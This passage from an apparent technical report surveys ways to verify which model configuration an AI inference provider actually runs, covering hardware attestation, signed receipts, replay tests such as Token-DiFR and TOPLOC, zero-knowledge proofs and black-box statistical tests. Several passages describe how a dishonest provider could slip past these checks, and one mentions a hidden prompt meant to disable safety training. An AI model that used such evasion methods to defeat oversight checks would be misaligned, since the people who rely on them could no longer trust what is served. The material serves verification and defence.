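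A provider could instead check the files once, before loading them. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* does this with a startup program that compares the downloaded weights with hashes stored in the attested software. Tinfoil objects to one-time checks in general because whoever controls the host machine could alter the disk between checking and loading. The objection doesn't apply if the files stay in protected memory after the check.

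Anyone can run Modelwrap on a public model and compare root hashes. With a private model, customers can tell only that the weights have stayed the same. An auditor who tested the private weights before release can record the root hash and later confirm that the same file is in service.

Some attested services do not measure the serving software or the model weights. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) reports an audit of one such service from Venice, a company that sells private access to AI models. The audit could verify much of the attestation chain, but because the measurements left out these two components, customers had evidence that the hardware was protected but no evidence of which model it was running.

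### When the attested program contains a switch

Verifying the weight file still leaves most of the configuration unverified. In the 32-configuration example, suppose the provider uses Modelwrap with the 16-bit file and fixes the precision in the measured startup settings. The customer can rule out the 16 configurations with 8-bit weights. But the server can turn each of the four modules on or off for each request, so 16 configurations remain, and the attestation report is the same for all of them. In eight of these, the cybersecurity module is on, although the provider promised it would be off.

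The attestation report shows which configurations are possible, but not which one was used for a given response. The same problem arises with reasoning effort, steering vectors and layer precision, which some servers lower when they are busy, because all three can change after startup without changing the measured program.

A provider can deal with this in several ways, and the best choice depends mainly on how often the setting changes.

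#### One image per configuration

The provider can build a separate software image for each configuration, with the setting locked at startup. Each of the 32 images has a different measurement, and the customer accepts only the measurement for the correct configuration. This approach needs no new technology and gives the clearest evidence.

It also loses the advantage of switching settings within a single copy of the model, because each image needs its own protected machine and its own copy. For a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, serving all 16 module settings at once would take 2,240 GB of GPU memory, instead of 140 GB for one switchable copy. To change a setting, the provider has to restart a machine and reload the weights.

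The provider can reduce the number of images by fixing only the settings it made promises about. A 16-bit image that can't turn on the cybersecurity module but can turn the other three on or off has eight possible configurations, all of which leave the cybersecurity module off as promised.

*PAL\*M* (2026) discusses a related idea, property attestation, in which the verifier checks whether the software has some property rather than which exact version is running. A trusted authority supplies the measurements of software that has the property. For example, a regulator could publish a list of images without a working cybersecurity module, and customers could accept any of them. Customers would then depend on the regulator's examination of those images.

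#### Recording every switch in a register

Some registers can also record events while the machine is running. Software can't write a value of its choice into such a register, but it can extend it:

new = hash(old, event)

Suppose the register holds R₁ after a startup with the cybersecurity module off. When the server turns the module on for another customer, the register becomes R₂ = hash(R₁, "cybersecurity on"). When it turns the module off again, the register becomes R₃ = hash(R₂, "cybersecurity off"). The setting is the same as it was at startup, but R₃ is different from R₁, and no later event can restore R₁.

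The events form a hash chain like a log's. The server gives the verifier its list of events, and the verifier checks it against the register in the signed report.

A customer can use this to check a single answer. If the register holds R₁ both before and after the answer, the server recorded no switch in between, and the module was off throughout. If the value changed from R₁ to R₃, the customer knows the module was on at some point, but not whether it was on while the server produced this answer.

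Registers are therefore suitable for settings that change rarely and apply to the whole machine, such as a default reasoning effort. They are a poor fit for a server that handles many customers' requests together and uses different modules for each, because several settings are active at once and a list of events can't show which setting applied to which answer.

The method also depends on the measured program recording each switch before making it. If the program changes a setting without extending the register, the register will not show the change.

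#### A signed receipt for each answer

For settings that vary by request, the attested program can sign a receipt that records the setting and includes hashes of the request and the answer. Anyone can inspect the program's source code to see where the receipt's values come from. If the code copies the module settings from the computation, the provider can still turn on the cybersecurity module, but it can't make the receipt show the module as off without changing the program and therefore its measurement.

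Producing a new hardware report for every receipt would be slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes two faster methods. The hardware can use a hash tree to cover a whole batch of requests with one report, or it can attest a signing key once, and the program then signs each receipt with that key. The weights also need hashing only once, at startup.

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes a fairly complete list of what to attest, including the weights, the serving code, the sampling settings, and the rules for changing activations, adjusting token scores and filtering text. The provider would sign and log every change to these rules. Such a record could have covered the steering vectors that Anthropic's original policy for Fable 5 allowed, as long as Anthropic could apply them only within the attested program.

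### The draft Attested Inference Receipt

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) is the most detailed public proposal for a receipt format. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Each receipt covers one request to one model and has 16 required fields and two optional ones. The fields differ in how a verifier can check them.

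| Field | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the model files | Compare it with a known hash |
| Hashes of the request and the answer | Recompute them from the customer's own copies |
| Nonce (optional) | Compare it with the number the customer sent |
| Measurements and hash of the hardware report | Obtain the hardware report and compare |
| Model name, version and time | No independent check; they depend on the program that signed |

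An attested program must create its signing key inside the protected area and include the public half in the hardware report to show that the key belongs to it. The verifier must check this link, or an attacker who has stolen the key could sign receipts elsewhere and attach a genuine report from another machine.

The receipt format has no field for modules, precision or reasoning effort, which is a serious gap for verifying a configuration. A provider can't add these fields because verifiers must reject a receipt with unknown fields. The model hash doesn't fill the gap because, as Tsyrulnikov notes, it identifies the files and not the computation.

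A provider might work around this by writing the precision and module settings into a configuration file that the model hash covers. The draft allows the hash to cover a manifest, a list of the model's files that may include configuration files. Each of the 32 configurations would then have its own model hash. The draft doesn't propose this use, and the hash would identify the running configuration only if the measured program applied the settings in the file.

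Tsyrulnikov suggests that a future version could add sampling settings such as temperature and the seed. But he warns that a verifier would have to trust the program's report of these settings, because the verifier generally can't recompute an answer exactly to check them.

A receipt's hardware report usually dates from the program's startup, so it doesn't prove when a particular answer was produced. A nonce shows the customer who sent it that the receipt is fresh, but it doesn't show this to an auditor who arrives months later. Receipts also don't show whether any others are missing, so detecting gaps still requires a public log.

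The draft covers only the main processor, so a receipt from a machine with a protected GPU is no evidence that the GPU was in its protected mode. Cyntrisec, Tsyrulnikov's company, has written a demonstration version. The full check, including the link between the key and the hardware report, works only on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where it was tested on a type of machine without a GPU. The full check for Intel's technology is left to future work.

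The IETF lists revision 02 of Tsyrulnikov's draft, dated July 5, 2026, as "Work in Progress", so it is not an approved standard. The draft is intended to be informational and expires on January 6, 2027, unless a new version replaces it. On March 3, 2026, Tsyrulnikov filed a disclosure with the IETF that names him as the holder of, or applicant for, a patent related to the draft, so companies may want to know the licence terms before adopting it.

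### What the verifier has to trust

Attestation replaces trust in the provider's statements with trust in several other parties, starting with the chip makers. If Intel, AMD or Nvidia builds a faulty chip or loses control of its signing keys, a false report can pass every check. Apple, which uses attestation for its cloud AI service, reduces this risk on Google's servers. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that components that could leak user data depend on at least two separate roots of trust from independent vendors.

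The verifier also has to know what the measured software does. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code is harmless. Someone has to read the source code and then confirm that it produces the expected measurement. That confirmation requires a reproducible build, in which the same source code always yields exactly the same program. Cohere describes its own code as open source and reproducibly built. *OpenPcc* (2026) calls the assurances of Google's Private AI Compute difficult to verify, because the code is closed and Google provides no program file to inspect.

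Reading the code matters because software can pass attestation checks and still give the operator access. In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests attested services every day, found that one group of models from the provider RedPill ran on a development version of the operating system that let the operator log in remotely with full control. These models passed the signature, nonce and GPU checks because the remote login was part of the measured software.

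Physical security matters too, because researchers have documented physical attacks on these chips. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key is authorized or was extracted by an attacker.

The usefulness of attestation depends on the suspected adversary. It can expose a reseller who swaps models to save money, or an engineer who deploys the wrong file. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of governing AI models in use and rates none of them adequate against a provider with the resources of a state.

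### Who offers attested inference

Cai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that hardware attestation was a promising answer to model substitution but depended on providers adopting it. As of late 2026, customers can buy hardware attestation from several companies, mostly for models whose weights are public.

The registry covers NEAR AI, RedPill, Tinfoil and Venice, whose listed models include versions of DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and OpenAI's open gpt-oss. In its May 2026 results, only one of 22 entries passed every automated check, but this overstates the problem. Some entries failed because a server timed out or no longer offered the model. All of Tinfoil's entries failed, yet Tinfoil was one of two providers to get the highest rating in the registry's manual audits.

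The registry also describes a case of model substitution. On May 5, 2026, a client program requested DeepSeek-V3.1 from NEAR AI and detected that the service had switched to a Qwen model without notice. It did this by comparing the model name in the evidence with the name it had requested. At the time, NEAR AI's gateway, the server that passes requests on, would have accepted any up-to-date Intel environment behind it, regardless of what software that environment ran.

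Cohere is a model developer that attests its own models. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the service became available on September 16 at no extra charge, and that it was unclear whether verification happened once at startup or for every request. According to Cohere's later documentation, the client checks the evidence in every session, and each response includes an attestation certificate covering the policy, processors and software. The documentation doesn't mention settings that vary by request.

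None of the leading closed models seems to be available to developers with hardware attestation. Ansari found in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any attested inference service, and that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock did not offer one through their APIs. In October, Fortanix (2026), a security company, announced that its software lets businesses run frontier laboratories' proprietary models in protected environments on their own premises. This is a vendor's claim about its product, and doesn't establish that any laboratory has released a model this way.

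Apple came closest in June 2026, when it extended Private Cloud Compute, its attested cloud service, to Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centers. HotHardware's *Apple Taps NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs In Google Cloud* identifies the model running there as AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which is closed. Shrivastava reports in *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech* that Apple's new models are based on Google's Gemini. Apple promised to publish the server programs for inspection, but MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported that the full set of protections would arrive gradually during testing. The service answers requests from Apple's own features, so it can't be used to verify Gemini as Google sells it.

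Frontier developers have their own reason to adopt attestation, because it can help protect their weights from theft. A developer can encrypt the weights and release the key only to a machine that passes the checks. Anthropic gives protecting weights as one of two main reasons for its research on confidential inference, which it says it is still building. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forecast from December 2025, gave about a 70% chance that both Anthropic and OpenAI would launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. Such a service could protect the weights and customers' data but still not reveal which modules, precision or reasoning effort produced an answer.

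## Re-running requests and proving the computation

An auditor who has drawn an entry from the log can test it by replay, which means running the request again on a trusted copy of the model and comparing the results. Because replay checks the answer itself, it can expose a wrong setting that left no trace in the log or the attestation report, but it requires a copy of the weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider show that it did the right computation without revealing the weights, although producing the proof usually takes far longer than producing the answer.

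### Replaying an answer with the same seed

A model writes one token at a time, but a verifier who has the whole answer can feed it through the model in a single pass and get the scores for every position. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that such a pass handles three to five times as many tokens per second as writing does, so replay takes a fraction of the computing time of the original request.

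Even an honest server's text may differ from the trusted copy's, so the verifier checks each token separately. It gives the trusted copy the provider's text up to that point and checks whether the copy would pick the same next token. A disagreement at one position doesn't affect later checks, because they also use the provider's text.

In Token-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues published in November 2025, the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, so they also add the same noise. For each possible token i, the verifier computes

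zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the logit, T the temperature and gᵢ the shared noise. The token with the highest z is the one the verifier would have picked. The score for the position is

δ = z(verifier's token) − z(claimed token)

If both picked the same token, δ is zero. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the provider's answer contains the words "the nurse checked the monitor while". The verifier disagrees with the last two words:

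| Verifier's token | Claimed token | δ |
|---|---|---|
| "chart": 4.10 + 0.35 = 4.45 | "monitor": 3.20 + 1.23 = 4.43 | 0.02 |
| "and": 5.00 + 0.40 = 5.40 | "while": 2.10 + 0.20 = 2.30 | 3.10 |

The first disagreement is harmless because a rounding difference of 0.02 is enough to reverse the order. The second is suspicious because the provider's logits would have to differ from the verifier's by more than 3 in total, which rounding rarely causes.

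Servers usually discard very unlikely tokens before sampling. If the verifier discards the claimed token, δ is infinite, so the method caps the scores. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the verifier discarded about one claimed token in 2,000. Among the remaining tokens, roughly one in 1,000 scored above 0.15 and fewer than one in 10,000 scored above 2. With the weights rounded to 4 bits, about one in 100 scored above 1. A single high score is therefore weak evidence, so the verifier averages the scores of many tokens.

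### How many tokens the verifier needs

Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens match in honest runs, though their detailed results range from 95% to almost 100%, depending on the model, chip and software. With the wrong configuration, about 92% of tokens still match for 4-bit weights and 96% to 97% for an 8-bit cache, so the verifier has to detect a small difference in match rates.

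They measure success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from the wrong configuration scores higher than a randomly chosen honest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. These are their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models they tested:

| Tokens | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
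| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The paper's main claim, that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, holds even for this model. An auditor who can accept false alarms on only 1% of honest batches needs more tokens, because under that limit the score for 4-bit weights is 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000 tokens.

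The slight temperature change is so hard to detect because the verifier accepted honest runs from two types of chip. When the provider and verifier used the same chip and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. The researchers didn't count runs from a different serving program as honest, because switching programs changed this model's choices about as much as an 8-bit cache did.

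Most answers are shorter than 3,000 tokens, so a verifier looking for an 8-bit cache has to combine several. The result then applies to the batch, not to any one answer. If the provider uses the 8-bit cache for one answer in twenty, the average score rises by only a twentieth as much, and the verifier needs a much larger sample.

Sharing the seed makes cheating harder. Without it, a verifier can still measure how improbable the claimed tokens are on average, but needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens to detect some changes, such as rounded weights. A provider can also defeat this simpler test by running the 4-bit model at a slightly lower temperature until the average looks right. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the simpler test performed close to chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

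### Spot checks on public services

At temperature 0 the server adds no noise, so a verifier can replay the answers without knowing the seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this method in November 2025 to check five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each company 2,000 prompts and compared the average scores with those of four versions they ran on their own machines.

Groq scored between the 16-bit version and the version with an 8-bit cache, which fits the near-16-bit service it advertised. SiliconFlow, which advertised FP8, scored close to the FP8 version. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the 16-bit version. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score therefore shows that a configuration differs from the reference, but not that it is worse.

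A dishonest provider could serve the full model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at every other setting. To check ordinary traffic, the verifier needs the seed and the sampling settings, so the log entry described earlier would need fields for both. The verifier also needs the full text of the request and the answer. If the log stores only hashes of these, the user can supply the text and the verifier can check it against the hashes.

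Some servers also use a small model to draft tokens that the large model then accepts or replaces. To allow replay, such a server would have to record how it arrived at each token. Karvonen and colleagues describe a way to verify these records but have not tested it.

The computation itself is cheap. Re-running a sample of 300 entries with 1,000 tokens each would take 300,000 tokens, which costs about a dollar at a few dollars per million tokens.

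### Comparing the model's internal numbers

When the provider and verifier pick the same token, the verifier can't tell how close their logits were. Activations contain much more information, but Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 of them per token in its last layer alone, or 8 KB at 16 bits each, which is too much to store for every token.

Activation-DiFR, a second method from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses these numbers. Both sides use a shared seed to create the same random table P, and compute a fingerprint

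f = P·a

where a is the list of activations and f is a much shorter list of, say, eight numbers. The verifier then measures the distance between the provider's fingerprint and its own. Random tables of this kind approximately preserve distances, so activations that are far apart almost always give fingerprints that are far apart.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, and 16 tokens were enough for an 8-bit cache, so the verifier can check short answers individually. It also doesn't need the sampling seed. However, the provider has to change its software to save the fingerprints while the model is answering.

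Once every 32 tokens, *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes the 128 largest activations in the last layer, because rounding distorts these the least. The provider treats each activation's position and value as a point, computes a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, just as a straight line passes through any two, and sends its 128 coefficients. This takes 258 bytes (2 per coefficient and 2 for a number needed to read them), compared with 768 for storing each value with its position. The verifier finds the 128 largest activations in its own run, evaluates the polynomial at their positions and compares the values.

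An answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a number that gives its rough size, or if the finer digits differ too much on average. Honest runs on different chips and software produced at most 28 exponent mismatches. A different model produced at least 125, and a hidden instruction to praise tacos in every answer produced at least 67. TOPLOC can therefore detect some hidden prompts, although Ong and colleagues expect small changes to a prompt to be much harder to detect.

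Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detects changes in precision with 100% accuracy, but that figure comes from distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit computation. A provider that wants to save money is more likely to switch from 16 bits to 8. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin for detecting that change, and reliable detection may require the provider and verifier to use the same hardware and attention software. Karvonen and colleagues tested both kinds of fingerprint on an 8-bit cache, with thresholds fitted to each model. In the hardest case, with different chips, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, and Activation-DiFR needed 7.25.

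A match on either kind of fingerprint shows that the provider ran the text through the large model, but not that the large model wrote it. A provider can generate the answer with a small model, run the finished text through the large model once, and send the fingerprints from that run. The verifier's replay will match because the activations depend only on the text and the large model.

Judging by Karvonen and colleagues' figures, a provider could save much of the compute by having a small model write the text and running the large model over it once, because one pass over a finished text takes much less compute than writing it. If the pass takes a quarter of the compute that the large model needs to write the text, and the small model takes a tenth, the provider saves about 65%. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the saving would be small, since the provider still has to run the correct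 model. Token-DiFR closes the loophole because the words also have to be the ones that the large model picks with the given seed. Its developers recommend combining the two methods for critical uses.

### Exact comparison

All these methods tolerate some difference, so a provider can make small changes that stay within the tolerance. Batch-invariant computation would remove the need for this tolerance by using the kernels mentioned earlier, which always add numbers in the same order. If the provider and verifier had the same model, software and chip, the verifier could compare the logits bit by bit, and could detect an 8-bit cache within a few tokens instead of the thousands it now takes.

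Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they restrict how a server can split the work to suit the current batch. Karvonen and colleagues give no figure for the slowdown. They expect statistical tests to remain necessary, because real services mix chips and software. A company that serves its models on three kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, would need a matching verification machine for each. It also couldn't limit the slower mode to audited requests, because it would then know in advance which requests the auditor will check.

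### Who can replay, and what replay could show about modules

Anyone with suitable hardware can replay the answers of a model whose weights are public. For a closed model, only the developer or an auditor given access by the developer can do this. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate verification server that runs alongside the servers that answer customers. It is meant to catch an intruder who smuggles out the weights by hiding them in ordinary answers, but the same checks also reveal faults. Since no customer is waiting for its results, this server can run on isolated hardware with software chosen for security instead of speed. An outside auditor could use such a server at the developer's site, after confirming that its weights have the same hash as the tested model's.

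Replay should also show which modules were on. No published test of this seems to exist, so the following is inferred from how GRAM and Token-DiFR work. In the 32-configuration example, suppose the auditor replays an answer about network security with the cybersecurity module off, as the provider promised. At one position, the server sent a technical term. The auditor's copy gives that term z = 3.6 and ranks an ordinary word highest, with z = 5.3, so δ is 1.7. With the module on, the auditor's copy also ranks the technical term highest, and δ is 0. Over several hundred tokens, the setting the server used should have the lowest average score.

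The provider promised 16-bit precision, which leaves 16 module settings to try. Each pass costs a third to a fifth as much as writing the answer, so trying all 16 costs roughly three to five times as much as the original answer. The auditor could also try intermediate settings, such as a module running at 30% strength.

GRAM's modules make little difference to general text, so an auditor would learn almost nothing about the cybersecurity module from an answer about cooking. The auditor should pick answers on the module's own subject, where the promise also matters most. A steering vector should also raise the scores of the answers it affects, because the trusted copy doesn't apply it, but the auditor has to find those answers first.

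### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that someone did a computation correctly, without revealing the secret numbers in it. For a language model, the secret numbers are the weights, and the process has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights. Like a hash, it is short and fixes the numbers, but the provider can also use it to prove statements about them.
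2. The provider turns all numbers into whole numbers, because the mathematics of the proof works only with these. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), who built a system called zkLLM, multiply each number by 2^16 and round it, so that a weight of 0.37 becomes 24,248.
3. The provider writes every operation in the network as an equation. This is simple for additions and multiplications. For other functions, both sides use a table that lists inputs with their outputs, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table.
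4. The provider runs the request, commits to the intermediate results, and proves that all the equations hold.

The provider combines billions of equations into polynomials, and the verifier tests these at random points instead of checking each equation. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. The number system in zkLLM has about 2^254 values, so a false claim about polynomials of degree one million would pass a random test with probability below 1 in 2^230.

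A proof can also include values that everyone sees, called public inputs, and the list of active modules could be one of them. In GRAM, this list would consist of the module switches mᵢ. The verifier would enter the promised switch values, and the proof would pass only if the provider had used them in every layer. One commitment to the weights would cover all 16 module settings, and the setting could change with every request. The proof would also fail if the provider had added an undeclared steering vector. The prompt would have to be a public input too, or match a hash that the user holds. Otherwise, the provider could give a valid proof for an altered prompt.

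No published system appears to prove module settings in this way. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's computation into reusable operations, each with its own proof method. This approach might suit a network with removable parts.

Precision is harder to prove because the proof covers a whole-number version of the model, while a normal server runs a 16-bit version. The two versions predict text almost equally well. Sun and colleagues measured a perplexity (lower is better) of 6.520 for the original 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 6.528 for the whole-number version. But the two versions can still pick different tokens, so the provider would have to serve the whole-number version and state that as its precision.

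### How long proofs take

*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) describes a system that can prove many kinds of neural network by breaking them into standard operations. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole answers, and saves time by certifying the finished text instead of proving each step of its generation, much as a verifier replays a text in one pass. The company Attestable announced the fastest result in August 2026, and noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* examines its claims.

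| System | Model | Proving | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | 2,646 s for one token | 100 s |
| Sun and colleagues | LLaMA-2-13B | 803 s for a text of 2,048 tokens, after 986 s once per model | 4 s |
| Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2 | 174 tokens per minute | 1 to 3.7 s |
| Gailly and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens per minute | 1 to 3.7 s |
| Attestable, as reported by noze | Gemma 4 31B | 53 tokens per second | 0.16 to 0.65 s |

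The hardware differs too much for a fair ranking. Chen and colleagues used ordinary processors with 4 TB of memory, while Sun and colleagues used a single graphics chip.

Some papers greatly overstate how long zkLLM takes. Ong and colleagues calculate that an answer of 2,000 tokens would take 23 days to prove and 18 days to check, and Karvonen and colleagues repeat the figures as 23 days for the commitment and 18 for the proof. Both multiply the times in the table by 2,000. But the 986 seconds are for the commitment, which the provider makes once per model, and the 803 seconds already cover a text of 2,048 tokens. If one pass over the finished text is enough, the proof takes about 13 minutes. It is less clear how much the proof covers, since Sun and colleagues describe it as covering the entire inference process, while Gailly and colleagues say zkLLM covers only specific components.

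*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. Attestable's result would make them feasible, since at 53 tokens per second, the proof for a 16,000-token text would take about five minutes on one chip. But noze points out that Attestable calls its results "alpha", has not named its proof system, and had published nothing by August 12 that would let others repeat its test. The system also rounds the numbers in matrix multiplications to integers.

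Other results are for much smaller networks. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's computation layer by layer, and its threat model includes providers that secretly use heavy quantization. According to noze, the largest complete layer with a measured proof has a width of 128, compared with 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Proving a random sample

Instead of proving every answer, a provider can publish the root of its log and then prove only the entries selected by a random draw. At zkLLM's speed, 300 proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 67 hours on one chip, or less than a day on three. The provider could also give customers an attested receipt with every answer and use the sampled proofs to check the hardware.

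Whether spot checks deter cheating depends on the penalty. If a substitution saves the provider one cent per answer and the auditor demands proof for one answer in 10,000, cheating pays unless the penalty for each detected case exceeds $100. The customer may also have acted on a bad answer long before the auditor finds it.

Sampling doesn't remove the problem with precision. If the provider answers customers with the ordinary 16-bit model and later tries to prove the whole-number version, some tokens will differ and an honest answer can fail. The provider could run the whole-number version for every customer, but it would be slower. Or it could prove only that δ stayed below an agreed limit at every position, which would allow normal rounding but also any cheating that stays under the limit.

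## Testing a service from outside

A customer without the weights or the provider's help can still send requests and study the answers. The usual method is to collect answers from a trusted reference and from the service, then test whether both sets could come from the same distribution. A model with fixed settings gives each possible answer to a request a fixed probability, so two services with the same configuration should give any particular answer at about the same rate.

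Any two sets of answers differ a little by chance. The verifier therefore sets a threshold for the difference, usually one that an honest service exceeds in 5% of tests. The power of a test is the probability that it flags a service that is different. A test with a power of 5% is useless, because it flags honest services just as often.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed model equality testing, which measures the gap between two sets of answers by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In the version that Cai and colleagues tested, the verifier takes two answers and counts the positions where both have the same token. If k stands for this count, the squared discrepancy is

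MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the reference, y and y′ are answers from the service, and E means the average over all such pairs. If both sources are the same, the three averages are equal and the result is 0.

Suppose the prompt asks for a digit. The reference answers "7" 80% of the time and "3" otherwise, while the service gives each half the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two service answers match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer matches a service answer with probability 0.5. MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

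To see whether chance could produce such a value, the verifier pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets, and computes MMD² again. The verifier does this 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of results at least as large as the original. A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the sources differ.

Cai and colleagues tried this on models with weights rounded to 8-bit whole numbers. For smaller models, the test's statistical power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, even when every answer came from the rounded model. The test worked better on larger models, but lost power when only a fifth of the answers came from the rounded version.

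Simpler methods did no better. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of a model, but the classifiers could tell the 8-bit version's answers from the original's with only about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. Similar classifiers can tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. When asked for their own size or precision, models answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts.

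### Ranking each answer

Model equality testing needs several answers to each prompt, and a provider could notice the repetition. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, describe a test that sends each prompt to the service only once. It has four steps:

1. The verifier sends the service 100 ordinary prompts, and generates 100 answers to each prompt on a local copy of the model.
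2. The local copy scores every answer. For each token, it lists all possible tokens from most to least likely and notes the position of the one in the answer. The score is the average logarithm of these positions, so predictable answers get low scores.
3. For each prompt, the verifier computes where the service's answer falls among the local ones: r = (a + U·b) / 100. Here a is the number of local answers with a lower score, b is the number with the same score, and U is a random number between 0 and 1.
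4. The verifier checks whether the 100 values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if both configurations are the same.

If the service's answer scores higher than 62 local answers and ties with 10, r lies between 0.62 and 0.72. For the last step, the verifier sorts the n values of r and measures their squared distance from even spacing:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

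where rᵢ is the i-th smallest value. A large ω² means that the service's answers are more predictable, less predictable or more extreme than the local copy's.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers from a rounded model between 0 and 100%, and averaged each test's power over this range. A test that can't detect the rounding would average about 0.05. Each test used 100 requests to the service.

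| Model | Rounded to | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |

This budget is often enough to detect 4-bit weights but usually not 8-bit weights. Detection also depends on the prompts, and on programming questions the rank test averaged only 0.136 for 4-bit Gemma. Hidden instructions are much easier to detect than rounding. When the service added a prompt meant to disable the model's safety training, the rank test averaged above 0.85.

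Zhu and colleagues also tested commercial services. For Llama 3.2 3B, the rank test flagged Nebius in 96% of trials and Novita in 99%, without showing what was different. For Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, MMD flagged every trial, while the rank test flagged 19%. The service omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers put the space back, MMD flagged 21% of trials.

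### Tracking token probabilities

A verifier who sees only text must repeat a request many times to estimate a token's probability. Suppose that probability falls from 50% to 47% when a provider changes the model's numerical precision. The verifier would need about 4,300 answers from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If the service reports the probability with each answer, and the reported value varies by about one percentage point between requests when the configuration stays the same, ten requests from each period are plenty.

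Timothée Chauvin and colleagues monitor a service by tracking the average log-probability of a single token and comparing it with the service's own past values. The verifier doesn't need a copy of the model, so the method also suits closed models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compares this method with other tests.

A shift in the average shows that something changed, but the change may be a harmless software update. If the service ran the wrong configuration from the start, that configuration won't cause a shift.

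### Asking for random strings

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* gets more evidence from text by using unusual prompts. Its method, IRIS, prompts the service for random digits or a string of zeros and ones. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain digits or avoiding long runs of the same digit.

The verifier first collects labelled answers from the reference and from likely substitutes. A program turns each answer into 179 numbers, such as how often each symbol appears, and a classifier learns which patterns are typical of which model. An answer that looks sufficiently untypical of the reference counts as a "tell". If a fraction ε of requests goes to a substitute and a fraction q of the substitute's answers are tells, the number of requests needed to see at least one of these tells with probability 1 − δ is

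n = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

The researchers applied this to a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, comparing a 4-bit version with the 16-bit original. When they asked for 16 random bits, 42% of the 4-bit model's answers were tells. If one request in ten goes to the 4-bit version, the formula gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one tell in 72 requests.

That figure is calculated from the measured rate of tells, not taken from a trial with 72 requests, and it makes detection look easier than it is. The threshold also counts about 5% of honest answers as tells, so 72 requests to an honest service would produce three or four tells. To keep false alarms and misses to 5% each, the verifier would need roughly 500 requests at these rates. If every answer came from the 4-bit model, about 13 requests would be enough.

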